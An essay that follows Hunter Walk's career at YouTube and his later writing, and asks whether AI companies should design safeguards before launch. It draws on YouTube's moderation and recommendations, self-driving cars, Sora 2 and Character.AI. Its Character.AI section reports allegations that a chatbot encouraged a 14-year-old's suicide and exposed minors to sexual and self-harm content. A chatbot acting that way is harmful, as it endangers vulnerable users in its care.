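# Hunter Walk, YouTube and the responsibilities of AI companies

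## Hunter Walk and YouTube up to 2013

Hunter Walk is a venture investor who led consumer product management at YouTube in the first years after Google bought it. Since 2013 he has backed startups through Homebrew, a firm he founded with Satya Patel. His career bears on whether AI companies should decide on safeguards while they build a product, an approach called safety by design, or add them once harm appears. YouTube is unusually well documented because a billion-dollar copyright suit made its founders' emails and its executives' sworn statements public.

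### From Second Life to Homebrew

In his short biography, Walk lists a history degree from Vassar, an MBA from Stanford, some management consulting and a year at *Late Night with Conan O'Brien*. According to a Stanford Law School speaker profile, his first job in Silicon Valley was at Linden Lab, as the founding product and marketing person for the online virtual world Second Life. He moved to Google in 2003 to manage product and sales for AdSense, which places ads on websites that match each page's content. A profile by the software company Affinity says he moved to YouTube in 2006, just after Google acquired it.

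Walk gave his fullest account of the job to Risman in about 2016, in *Hunter Walk on product management*. He recalled a company of about 65 people who worked away from Google's main campus. He wanted to turn a craze into a lasting consumer product, earn money for Google and the people posting videos, and give rights owners tools that would make fan uploads "productive as opposed to destructive." During his time, the product team grew from three people to more than 30, and views grew from 100 million to over four billion.

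Walk says the work of that period included a deal that made YouTube the only outside app on the first iPhone, and agreements with Twitter and Facebook. YouTube also had a product manager work closely with the support staff, whose job included enforcing community standards. Walk's group wanted to judge support contacts with users by what the company learned from them as well as by how quickly staff handled them.

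In a profile that The Juice reposted, Walk says he led YouTube's product from 2007 to 2011, so not everything YouTube did before 2013 can be credited to him. He stayed at the company after that, and shortly before leaving he was working with YouTube for Good, a team that helped nonprofits use the site, according to *Hunter Walk Leaves Google After 9 Years To Start VC Firm* (2013). In February 2013, in *I'm Feeling Lucky*, Walk (2013) told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years and two months. His new venture fund was planned to be $25 million, according to Vator's *Google and Twitter execs team up for new fund* (2013).

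### What YouTube had at launch

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, rules and tools a company uses to prevent and handle harm that people do through its product. Content moderation is the part of that work that involves deciding what users may post or generate, and removing or restricting the rest. A recommendation system is software that chooses what to show a user next, usually by predicting what that user will watch or click. It strongly affects how many people come across a video that the company allows on its site.

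YouTube had almost no system for moderating videos when it opened in April 2005, so its three founders looked at them themselves. YouTube's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*, a 2010 brief in a suit brought by the media company Viacom, lists videos the founders rejected that first summer, including clips from *Charmed* and *Family Guy*, a Britney Spears video and baseball footage. The brief was written to defend YouTube, and Viacom read the same founders' emails as evidence that they wanted pirated clips for the traffic. The quotations from both sides show the founders making up rules as they went. They argued over whether stunt videos belonged on a site for personal clips and whether a news item about a Philippine election scandal counted as a lawful use.

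By September 2005, YouTube's founders were building a button for viewers to flag videos as inappropriate or as copyright violations. That month a board member asked what to do about "racy" uploads, and the co-founder Steve Chen suggested leaving some borderline videos up but removing them from the browse and search pages. YouTube never adopted the idea, according to its lawyers, but it shows that the founders saw early on that hosting a video and promoting it are separate decisions. According to a later YouTube post on how it makes policy, the site has had written rules on acceptable content, the Community Guidelines, since its earliest days.

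YouTube kept the copyright flag for two weeks. Users flagged 53 videos, including a parakeet, two hamsters and a Pepsi commercial, and YouTube concluded that viewers could not tell authorized clips from unauthorized ones. Viacom said YouTube dropped the flag to avoid learning what was on its site.

A legal procedure replaced it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives a site that stores users' material a "safe harbor" from damages for their infringements. To qualify, the site must remove an infringing item once it knows of it or receives a proper notice, must not profit directly from infringement it can control, and must close the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to monitor users' material. In the fall of 2005, with new investors and legal advice, YouTube registered an agent to receive notices and adopted a repeat-infringer rule. In March 2006 it hired its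 first lawyer, Zahavah Levine, and gave copyright owners a tool for sending notices with one click, although Viacom complained that YouTube did not specifically offer it the tool until February 2007.

That same month Jawed Karim, a co-founder who had already left, brought a memo to a board meeting. He noted that YouTube had no legal duty to monitor the site but urged it to remove "blatantly illegal" clips anyway, for public relations. The board did not discuss the memo, though staff were by then spot-checking for *South Park* and *Family Guy*. All of this happened before Walk arrived.

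In *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*, a podcast by YouTube investor Sequoia Capital, Levine remembers the company receiving hundreds and sometimes thousands of copyright takedown notices a week, and Chen says the legal threat more or less forced the founders to sell. Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in November 2006. A few months later, Viacom sued over copyright for more than a billion dollars.

In its first ruling in that case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York said a jury could find that YouTube "welcomed" infringing material, since popular clips raised its advertising income (*Opinion and Order*, 2010). But YouTube had swiftly removed each item that owners identified, and the court held that it qualified for the safe harbor. A company could thus meet its legal duty by promptly removing infringing material once owners identified it, and the statute didn't require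 it to build anything to find infringement in advance.

### Why people could not watch everything

The founders' method had failed because users were uploading too much video for employees to watch. In June 2010, by the court's figure, users were uploading over 24 hours of video every minute. Twenty-four hours is 1,440 minutes, so 1,440 people would have had to be watching at every moment to keep up at normal speed. At that rate, users would upload about 241,920 hours of video a week, enough to occupy 6,048 employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, breaks or second opinions.

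The same calculation works for other dates. YouTube's *Keynote Address at the MIPCOM conference, the world's audiovisual content market*, an early speech to television executives, gives the rate as 13 hours, and YouTube's later post on policy gives it as over 500 hours.

| Hours uploaded per minute | People watching at any moment | Staff on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 780 | 3,276 |
| 24 | 1,440 | 6,048 |
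| 100 | 6,000 | 25,200 |
| 500 | 30,000 | 126,000 |

These are upper estimates, because a moderator can skim. If moderators judged each video from a tenth of its length, YouTube would need a tenth of the staff, or 2,520 people at 100 hours of uploads a minute. Google could have afforded that, but a company that relies on people to review every video has to expand its staff in proportion to uploads.

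In practice, human reviewers see only the videos that a viewer's flag, an owner's notice or a piece of software picks out, so a harmful video that all of these miss stays up however good the reviewers are. In YouTube's later system, software picks out suspect videos and, for most kinds of violation, a moderator confirms or rejects the choice before YouTube acts. YouTube discovers that it has wrongly removed a video mainly when someone complains. In one three-month period it removed more than 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos.

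For copyright, more reviewers would not have been enough anyway. A reviewer can recognize a clip from *Saturday Night Live* but can't tell whether NBC wants it on YouTube. When the sketch "Lazy Sunday" spread on the site in December 2005, YouTube co-founder Chad Hurley wrote to NBC to ask whether it had authorized the clip. NBC took more than a month to reply that it had not. Viacom's own marketing agencies were posting Viacom clips. YouTube's witnesses told the court that screening by hand was ineffective and did not scale. Viacom objected that they gave no figures for how often staff had judged correctly. That is a fair objection to the evidence, but the arithmetic does not depend on those figures.

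### Content ID

YouTube's answer was to let owners supply the missing knowledge in advance and let software do the watching. Levine says the company built Content ID, its system for matching uploads to owners' files, with Google's money and while it was fighting Viacom. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later described in detail how the system worked around 2020:

1. A rights owner gives YouTube a reference file of a song, film or program. YouTube admits only owners with a large body of original material that users often upload, which in practice favors studios, networks and record labels.
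2. Software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary of its sound or pictures that makes it possible to recognize a copy without comparing whole files.
3. The system checks every upload against the database. It can also match older videos, when an owner adds a file or YouTube changes the software. A few seconds can be enough: one owner claimed less than a second of a ten-hour video of white noise.
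4. The owner's standing choice takes effect. The owner can block the video, take advertising revenue from it or receive its viewing statistics.
5. The uploader may dispute the claim, and the owner has 30 days to release or uphold it. If the owner upholds it, the uploader may appeal, and the owner must then give way or send a formal DMCA takedown. A takedown puts a "strike" on the account, and three strikes within 90 days end it.

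EFF argues that this procedure has in effect replaced fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Fair use depends on context, which a fingerprint doesn't capture. EFF found music critics leaving out the passages they were discussing, and reviewers choosing the shortest excerpt over the best one. In 2020 New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on how experts judge similarity between songs. The video included the songs, and Content ID flagged it. The school's copyright specialists were sure the video was lawful, but could not work out whether the school would lose its channel if a challenge failed.

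YouTube points to the dispute process and says it can expel owners who claim too much. Levine adds that an overwhelming majority of owners choose to leave videos up and share in the revenue. This is a good answer to the charge that Content ID removes videos from the site. It is a weaker answer to a critic whose use was lawful from the start, because an owner who collects the advertising money from that critic's review counts as having licensed it. A low number of disputes can't settle the matter either, since it could mean that claims are accurate or that uploaders are afraid to dispute them. EFF's evidence of fear comes largely from interviews with three established video makers, which is enough to show that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

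Walk's exact role in this is hard to determine. He had listed tools for rights owners among his aims, and the system took shape while he ran the product. But YouTube's witness on fingerprinting was David King. Walk's declaration dealt with the variety and social value of what people posted, and Viacom dismissed parts of it as "generalized and conclusory." Fingerprinting had also entered YouTube's plans through licensing. Viacom noted that YouTube agreed in 2006 to provide it to Warner Music as part of a licensing deal. Viacom alleged that YouTube withheld the technology from owners who would not license their work, which YouTube denied.

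### From views to watch time

People other than Walk were responsible for the 2012 change to YouTube's recommendations. Until then, YouTube ranked videos in its "related" and "recommended" lists by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), published that March, compared this to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Viewers click before they see any of the video, so a tempting title or picture can be enough to get a click. After the change, YouTube favored videos that kept people watching. In August it explained the new emphasis on watch time, the minutes users spend viewing, and in October it extended the change to search, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

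When YouTube switched from views to watch time, daily views fell by about 20 percent in one day, according to VideoNuze. It quoted Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who had taken over search and recommendations in early 2011. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought minutes watched were a better sign that people liked what they found, and because it wanted people to watch more. In its August explanation, YouTube wrote that households still watched several hours of television a day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do." In October, it described the first results from search as "less clicking, more watching." YouTube used watch time both to counter misleading titles and as a growth target, and the argument over its harms came later.

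Walk credits his successor with shifting YouTube's focus from views to viewing time. The successor was evidently Shishir Mehrotra, whom Kafka (2014) names as YouTube's head of product. By Walk's account, staff had celebrated the first billion views but grown numb to each billion after it, and his successor gave them the new problem of raising daily viewing from 15 minutes per viewer to 30 or 60. Walk told Risman he was not sure he could have made the change himself. He said he had "grown up in this view count environment" and wanted to get to 10 billion views.

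## What Walk has written about platforms and AI since 2013

Since leaving Google, Walk has discussed technology companies' duties in short blog posts and interviews. He drew on YouTube most directly when other companies were launching live video. His fullest argument about how much risk the public should accept concerns cars.

### Violent footage and live video

In July 2016, Walk compared the problems of Facebook Live, which lets people broadcast video as they film it, with ones he had seen at YouTube. Walk (2016), in *What YouTube Taught Me About Facebook Live & Violent Footage*, recalls sitting on YouTube's Policy Committee while he ran the product. The committee brought together people from several departments to advise the teams that maintained the site's rules on acceptable content. Some topics were funny, such as what counts as a "fetish video," but he thought no document at the company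 mattered more than those rules and their enforcement.

YouTube's rules restricted graphic violence. Protests in the Middle East, and eventually the Arab Spring, then produced violent footage that the public had good reason to see, so YouTube had to decide formally when "newsworthiness" justified an exception. This is a problem for the view that a company should settle its safeguards before launch, because the people who wrote the rule had not foreseen one of the site's most valuable uses. A filter that strictly enforced the original rule would have removed the protesters' videos too.

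YouTube's support for activists was also haphazard. Until the company put real work into it, Walk wrote, the good it did was anecdotal and at risk of being lost while staff concentrated on revenue and celebrities. He hoped that Facebook and Periscope, a rival live-video app, would support activists with engineering resources and policy decisions. So he did want companies to staff and build for a sensitive use of their products, though these products were already in use.

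Walk discussed timing in *Homebrew's Hunter Walk*, an interview with Digiday, a trade publication on media and advertising. The interview probably dates from around the end of 2017, since he mentions YouTube chief executive Susan Wojcicki's talk of hiring thousands of reviewers. That December, Tubefilter (2017) reported her plan for a team of 10,000, which followed an outcry over disturbing children's videos.

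Walk told Digiday he didn't know whether companies should have held back live video until they had a foolproof way to prevent "100 terrible ways" of using it. But he said waiting would punish the 99 percent of people who do interesting things with it. He preferred to trust users and have systems that stop those who abuse that trust from doing it again.

That works well against someone who keeps uploading pirated films, since each upload does limited damage and closing the account prevents the rest. It works badly against someone who broadcasts a killing, because the first offense may be the only one and does most of the harm. A company could also open the feature first to accounts with a clean history, or make sure reviewers can cut off a broadcast quickly, without first solving all hundred problems.

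Walk was more critical about staffing. He said companies had "under-resourced" customer support and content review, and he welcomed the new hiring as a sign that they would give up some profit to enforce their rules. He also saw the hiring as an admission that clever engineers might not be able to automate the work completely. Even 10,000 reviewers would have been far too few to watch every upload.

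In the same interview he came close to saying that YouTube should have expected more misuse. During his years there, "content quality" meant dogs on skateboards, and staff were "too optimistic" that letting anybody upload what they had filmed would make the site a platform for truth. He described well-meaning people making decisions with partial information, at a scale where one error could affect thousands. Walk blamed the failure on optimism, though, and did not name a safeguard that YouTube should have built in his time.

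Brand safety is an advertiser's concern that its ads will run next to material that embarrasses it. Walk thought the alarms about it were overblown. He supported giving advertisers more information and control, but said they underestimate viewers' ability to understand what they are watching. One bad placement among millions may horrify a chief marketing officer, but consumers don't react the same way. Walk may well be right about the damage to brands, but the harm a video does to the people who watch it or appear in it is a separate matter. Advertisers are also among the few outsiders who can quickly cost a platform money. If their alarm soon passes and they keep spending, as Digiday says they do, the platform has less financial reason to hire reviewers before the next scandal.

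### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Walk saw Google's early work on self-driving cars, and Homebrew later invested in the first funding round of Cruise, a San Francisco company developing them. He was writing about their safety by 2017. Walk (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars are (a) magical, (b) ready*, sums up that year's post as a question: do these cars need to be safer than today's drivers, equally safe or less safe? Walk, in *I deeply regret not paying more attention to AI as a field*, adds that he had worried in 2017 that people would measure safety in an "illogical and emotional" way. (The regret in that title belongs to Alex Heath, a reporter he interviewed.)

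In June 2023, *I Can't Stop Marveling at SF's Driverless Cars* (Walk, 2023) described the wonder Walk and his daughter felt at seeing vehicles from Cruise and Waymo, Google's sister company, on San Francisco's streets. He conceded that the cars were not perfect. He was more interested in how they handle left turns than in the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit.

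He made his case in December 2024, using a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, 88 percent fewer than the 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92 percent fewer than the expected 26. Walk noted that the advantage held even against newer human-driven cars, and he expected it to grow as the software improved and more cars could communicate with one another.

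More than 40,000 Americans die in traffic accidents each year. Walk thinks that requiring self-driving cars to be free of errors ignores those deaths, and that if the cars can save any of these lives, the country should adopt them as fast as it can. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose self-driving cars took over a tenth of all driving and killed people at half the human rate. Human drivers would then kill 36,000 people a year and self-driving cars 2,000, for a total of 38,000. The change would save 2,000 lives, but newspapers could also report 2,000 deaths caused by software. In 2017, Walk worried that the public would judge the cars by the deaths they caused.

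A year later, Walk joked that he had urged regulators to "let more people die to move this space forward." That misstates the 2024 post, in which he accepted deaths caused by self-driving cars because he expected fewer deaths overall. Walk called the post's title "cheeky." He also approved of a plan by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to make it easier for companies to release fully driverless vehicles if they handed over more data. Requiring companies to produce evidence in order to expand is a safeguard designed in advance.

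His evidence was stronger on injuries than on deaths. The difference between two injury claims and 26 is far too large to be luck. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths is about 1.3 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have caused only about a third of a death over the distance in the study, and would have had about a 70 percent chance of causing none. A fleet would need to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was less deadly than the average driver.

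Waymo's newer figures narrow the gap because they cover crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, and its cars do better than human drivers on both. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) still answers "We Don't Know."

Some people also object to comparing death rates at all. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays their argument that a drug company cannot escape trial rules by pointing out that cancer would have killed people anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The drug comparison is a good reason to demand evidence before a company puts its cars on public roads, particularly since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. It is a weaker reason to demand perfection, because regulators approve drugs that harm some patients if the benefits are large enough. Walk proposes a similar standard for cars.

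So his argument doesn't rule out early safeguards, but a comparison of death rates can miss problems like those in an accident involving Cruise. In October 2023, four months after his admiring post, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. According to Bloomberg, a human driver would probably have stopped, but the robotaxi rolled 20 feet to the curb, dragging the pedestrian along. The victim survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the accident, and General Motors, its owner, closed it in December 2024.

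Because the pedestrian lived, the accident would not appear in a count of deaths. To prevent it, Cruise would have had to decide beforehand what a car should do when someone may be underneath it. A company's cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still lack a safeguard like that, so the company needs to check for both. Walk published his post the same month General Motors closed Cruise. He disclosed his investment in Cruise but did not mention the accident.

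### Children, online mobs and AI

Walk's blog touches on harm to children mostly through other people's words. In the 2024 interview *I will say that a lot of tension arose from Googler's expectations*, Walk asked Javier Soltero, a former Google and Microsoft executive, what he wished more people understood. Soltero chose the effect of phones and tablets on children. He said few parents he met knew even the basic ways to limit screen time and apps, and he wanted Apple and Google to advertise those controls as energetically as their cameras. Walk thanked him and did not pursue the subject. Soltero's point is useful to anyone designing safeguards, because a control that parents have to find and switch on protects few children if hardly any parents know about it.

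In December 2025 Walk commented on an essay by Renée DiResta, who writes about online rumors and propaganda. X users had named and harassed a Brown University student they wrongly suspected of a mass murder. Walk was horrified that powerful people in technology had joined in, and his first reaction was that this was closer to shouting fire in a crowded theater than to free speech. DiResta argued that it should be much easier for private individuals in the student's position to sue for defamation. Walk called this an "interesting third rail" and made it a question in his headline, but he did not say whether he agreed.

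Defamation suits may deter some people, but they punish the accuser after the accusation has spread. X could act earlier, for example by slowing the spread of posts that accuse a private person of a crime. Walk does not discuss the site's design in his comment. His reaction fits what he told Digiday eight years earlier, that he wanted to trust users and deal with those who abused that trust.

Most of what Walk has written about AI itself concerns its usefulness and price. In *Sanzo is at its best when we serve as a bridge* (2024), he called AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, one of his favorite subjects in the field. He gave a fuller view at the end of 2025, after relatives spent the holidays asking him whether AI was a bubble, in *My Mother-in-Law Wanted to Visit a Data Center*, which splits the question into four.

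| Kind of bubble | Walk's answer | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | No | AI matters as much as the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing or the smartphone did |
| Investment | Likely yes | Data centers and chips may earn less than investors expect, but they will remain useful, as in the telecom buildout |
| Valuation | Absolutely yes, in private markets | He refers readers to an essay on the irrationality of venture capital |
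| Revenue | No | Customers have years of adoption ahead of them |

Walk wrote that people can believe in AI, as he did, without assuming that it will reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. He expected large benefits from using AI for simple repetitive work and for very advanced tasks such as drug discovery. Work in between seemed harder to him at the time, especially where it needs judgment, offline steps or "five 9s" accuracy (99.999 percent, or one error in 100,000). A system that accurate would still make 10,000 errors in a billion uses, the same problem of scale he had described at YouTube.

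In a set of links from January 2026, Walk recommended an essay in which Kushal Chakrabarti, a startup adviser, argues that how reliable AI has to be depends heavily on the use. A company that agreed would have to decide which uses to allow before it could say whether its model was safe enough. In the same set of links, Walk wondered whether AI would excite him or frighten him as an existential risk if he were 20 years younger.

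Walk does not argue in any of these texts that AI companies should design safeguards before they grow, but one of his estimates supports that position. He believed that if developers stopped improving their models immediately, society would still need three to five years to work out how to use what it already had, because organizations have to change their processes and strategies as well as buy the tools. If that is right, a company could delay its next model for a year to work on safety and its customers would lose fairly little, whereas a year's delay with cars would, by his reasoning, lead to deaths.

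Walk used the estimate to defend AI revenues and did not draw this conclusion from it. Parts of his post count against the conclusion. Better models might speed up drug discovery, so a delay could lead to deaths there too. He also admits that his industry has strong incentives to "play the game right now," whether or not there is a bubble. A company that paused alone could lose business to competitors even if the public lost almost nothing.

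### What Walk stands to gain

Walk is part of the industry he writes about. Homebrew's investments include Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft. Homebrew also led the first funding round of Graphite, whose tools help programmers check code. Cursor, an AI coding company, bought Graphite in December 2025. Walk also puts his own money into many other venture funds, and he says the investments he holds through AngelList, an online investing service, are usually $10,000 to $50,000. Some of his ties are personal. Wojcicki, whose hiring of reviewers he praised, had been his manager at Google for three years.

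General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 for $1 billion, including performance incentives, according to Fortune. Cruise had 40 employees at the time and had not launched a product. Walk considers it an outsized early success for Homebrew's first fund. At that price, even a 2.5 percent stake would bring an investor $25 million, as much as Homebrew had planned to raise for the whole fund.

All the posts on self-driving cars described here came after the sale, so Walk probably had little money invested in Cruise when he wrote them. That weakens the charge that he was promoting an investment, although he had good reason to think well of the technology. The dates also show a problem with relying on early investors to insist on safeguards. General Motors, which had bought Cruise seven years before the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian, had to deal with the consequences.

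Venture funds need their companies to become valuable, and the larger the fund, the more valuable those companies must become. Walk told Digiday that a $1 billion fund with a 10 percent stake in a company needs the company to sell for $10 billion to earn back the fund. Homebrew's funds were under $100 million, so a sale at $300 million to $700 million could earn back one of them. A smaller fund can therefore be more patient, though it still profits from growth.

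Walk praises patience in founders. Graphite's founders shut down an earlier product that had paying or trial customers because they thought they could build something better, although Walk thinks they could have used it to raise more money in the excited market of the time. He tells founders to use a company's first stage to experiment and learn, and warns them against forcing growth. Following that advice would give founders time to work on safeguards before their product spread, but Walk's stated reason for it is that the company will end up with a better product.

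## Whether YouTube's later record and AI launches support building safeguards early

The best-known criticism of YouTube's 2012 decision to rank videos by watch time came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the site's recommendations. He argued that a system that maximizes viewing time will favor conspiracy theories, because people who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying will spend more time on YouTube. The software could do this without anyone at the company intending it, just by learning which videos kept people watching.

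Chaslot wrote a program that searched YouTube for a phrase, recorded the video listed as "Up Next," opened it and repeated the process. The program had no viewing history, so past viewing could not explain the results. Between August and November 2016 it collected 8,000 videos, half from searches for "Trump" and half from searches for "Clinton." Reporters at the Guardian found that the videos leaned against Hillary Clinton by about six to one, whichever name the program had searched for. Google said it strongly disagreed with the research.

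Chaslot's program always took the top suggestion. A viewer who takes it half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five times in a row. But YouTube plays the top suggestion automatically, so a viewer who does nothing follows the same path as the program. Recommendations also accounted for about 70 percent of the time people spent on the site. The lean against Clinton may also partly reflect what people were uploading that autumn.

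In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its co-founder Steve Chen had suggested something similar more than 13 years earlier, in September 2005. Employees had since raised the idea again. Bloomberg reported that one of them wanted to stop recommending videos that fell just short of breaking the hate-speech rules, and that managers responded to this and similar proposals by advising staff not to rock the boat.

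### What the audits measured

Researchers still disagree about how much harm YouTube's recommendations did. *AutoLike* (2025) describes how Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) started from a few channels they knew to be radical and found related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's suggestions. They charted routes by which a viewer could move from contrarian commentators to the alt-right, a white-nationalist movement. By contrast, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that YouTube favored mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). That paper also describes later research that traces most extreme viewing to subscriptions and links from other sites.

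Chen and colleagues compared how people reached videos on YouTube. According to Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, they found that YouTube recommended harmful videos mainly to people who already subscribed to channels that posted such videos, and that roughly half of the recommendations shown beside harmful videos led to more of them.

These findings can all be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 viewers subscribe to extremist channels, and that YouTube recommends an extremist video to subscribers one time in four and to everyone else one time in 1,000. If each viewer gets one recommendation, the 20 subscribers will see five extremist videos recommended in total, and the other 980 viewers about one. A program with no watch history would almost never be shown an extremist recommendation. An audit that starts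 from extremist channels would find many, and a study of real viewers would find that about 84 percent of extremist recommendations go to 2 percent of the audience.

Ledwich and Zaitsev gathered recommendations without logging in to an account, so their study most resembles the program with no viewing history. Their work also came out after YouTube had announced its change, so it does little to refute Chaslot's account of 2016. Haroon and colleagues supplied the missing viewing history by training thousands of bots, automated browsers that imitate viewers with particular tastes. The bots can show what YouTube would offer such viewers, but not how many of them exist or whether they would click.

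Ballard thinks the improvement leaves a serious problem, because YouTube may now promote extremist videos to the people most likely to believe them. He also notes that YouTube removed many channels devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory only in 2020, and many channels involved in the January 6 attack on the U.S. Capitol only after the attack. His criticism of YouTube's timing is fair, and it also shows the limits of the 2019 safeguard, which could reduce accidental exposure but did little about audiences that had already formed.

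Most of the evidence concerns American politics in English, but recent audits have begun to look elsewhere. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran bots on computers in Kyrgyzstan with browsers set to Kyrgyz, and recorded what YouTube offered on the homepage, in search, in the sidebar and through autoplay. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examined the French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its bots opened a random video, let autoplay choose four more and recorded up to 20 recommendations at each step, which researchers then labeled by source and political orientation. Both audits show what YouTube offers a new user. *AutoLike* mentions earlier interviews and bot tests in Ethiopia, which found that YouTube could recommend sexual videos to people searching for ordinary things such as a television show. A safeguard that works in English may therefore do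 little in a language the company has given less attention.

*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) tests whether what people read on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Each bot visits 20 news articles from one political or misinformation category and then returns to YouTube's homepage. If the visits change the recommendations there, even a viewer with no YouTube history does not start from a neutral position.

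It will be hard for outsiders to determine how harmful YouTube's recommendations were before 2019. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube's public data interface once let researchers collect recommendations in bulk but no longer does. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audit results on that platform are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. YouTube could have kept a record of its recommendations from the start and opened it to researchers. That would not have prevented any harm directly, but researchers would have learned much earlier whether Chaslot was right.

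### The teen-addiction trial

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Given her age, she would have started using YouTube around 2012, the year the company adopted watch time.

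Her lawyers avoided Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post, by suing over the products' design. They compared autoplay, endless scrolling, constant notifications and beauty filters to a "digital casino." The companies replied that no science proves that social media causes mental illness, that her records indicated abuse at home and that her therapist had never documented social media as a cause. Google also said YouTube was a streaming service, not a social media site.

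The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned YouTube 30 percent of the total, or $1.8 million. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with Kaley on every question, according to Good Morning America. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July. In a second test case, Google settled on confidential terms and the plaintiff dropped his claims against Meta without payment, according to the Daily Journal.

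The verdict is weak evidence of how much autoplay harms children in general. The jury had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in one person's troubles, and the most damaging internal documents that Michigan Public quotes came from Meta. The verdict is better evidence that a company can be liable for the features it chose even when it is not liable for the videos. About 2,000 similar suits are pending. If YouTube lost them all at $1.8 million each, it would owe about $3.6 billion, although the second case shows why that figure is not a reliable forecast. Turning autoplay off for young children would have been simple in 2012, but it would have worked against YouTube's aim of raising viewing time.

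### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes video from text, on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. The Decoder reported that at launch the app let people freely use established characters unless studios opted out. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders finer control, closer to an opt-in system. OpenAI also restricted videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., but only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

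OpenAI could easily have foreseen the copyright dispute, because YouTube had faced a similar one 20 years earlier with far less warning. OpenAI also knew how to build an opt-in rule, since the Sora app already asked living people for permission before others could put their faces in a video.

Such a rule is harder to enforce for characters, because Content ID can only match copies, and a newly generated video of Mickey Mouse is not a copy of any file. OpenAI would have needed software to recognize the character in the request or the finished video, and some users would have got around it by describing a mouse in red shorts. But OpenAI could have stopped the most obvious cases by refusing requests that named a character until its owner agreed.

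Early safeguards probably would not have saved Sora. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The following March OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the deal ended before any money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports OpenAI's explanation that demand for computing was growing and the team would focus on robotics research. Downloads had also fallen 45 percent by January.

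An earlier opt-in rule might have reduced OpenAI's early success. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and free use of famous characters may have attracted some users before OpenAI tightened the rule. YouTube had a similar incentive to tolerate unlicensed clips in its first years.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or personalities that users invent. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas started the company in 2021. By 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion.

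In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she alleged a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his life, and argued that the companies should be held responsible for harm to minors from "foreseeable use." Other families followed with claims about sexual content, self-harm and violence. Character.AI added its main protections for minors as pressure grew.

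| Date | Pressure on the company | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | A pop-up with a suicide-prevention hotline, and stricter filtering for minors |
| December 2024 | More families' lawsuits | A separate model for users under 18, and parental controls |
| November 2025 | Mounting lawsuits and regulators' questions | A ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, with age checks |

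Some of these protections worked poorly. When Futurism tested chatbots devoted to suicide, the hotline pop-up rarely appeared, even after reporters said explicitly that they were suicidal. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint that the service still lacked parental controls, adequate filtering and effective checks to keep out children under 13. The company had announced parental controls in 2024, so the dispute on that point is presumably about whether those features count as parental controls.

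The need for all three measures was foreseeable. The service accepted users from the age of 13 and offered them companions that could talk about anything, including romance. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has represented families suing the company, told Bloomberg Law that the company should have included age limits in its release plan. An enforced limit of 18 would have kept Setzer out, but he might have lied about his age, and early age checks would have made mistakes. Nobody knows whether a working pop-up would have changed what happened to him. The case for adopting the measures early is that each offered some chance of preventing a death at a modest cost. Jain also points out that adults can be vulnerable to the same designs, and an age limit would not protect them.

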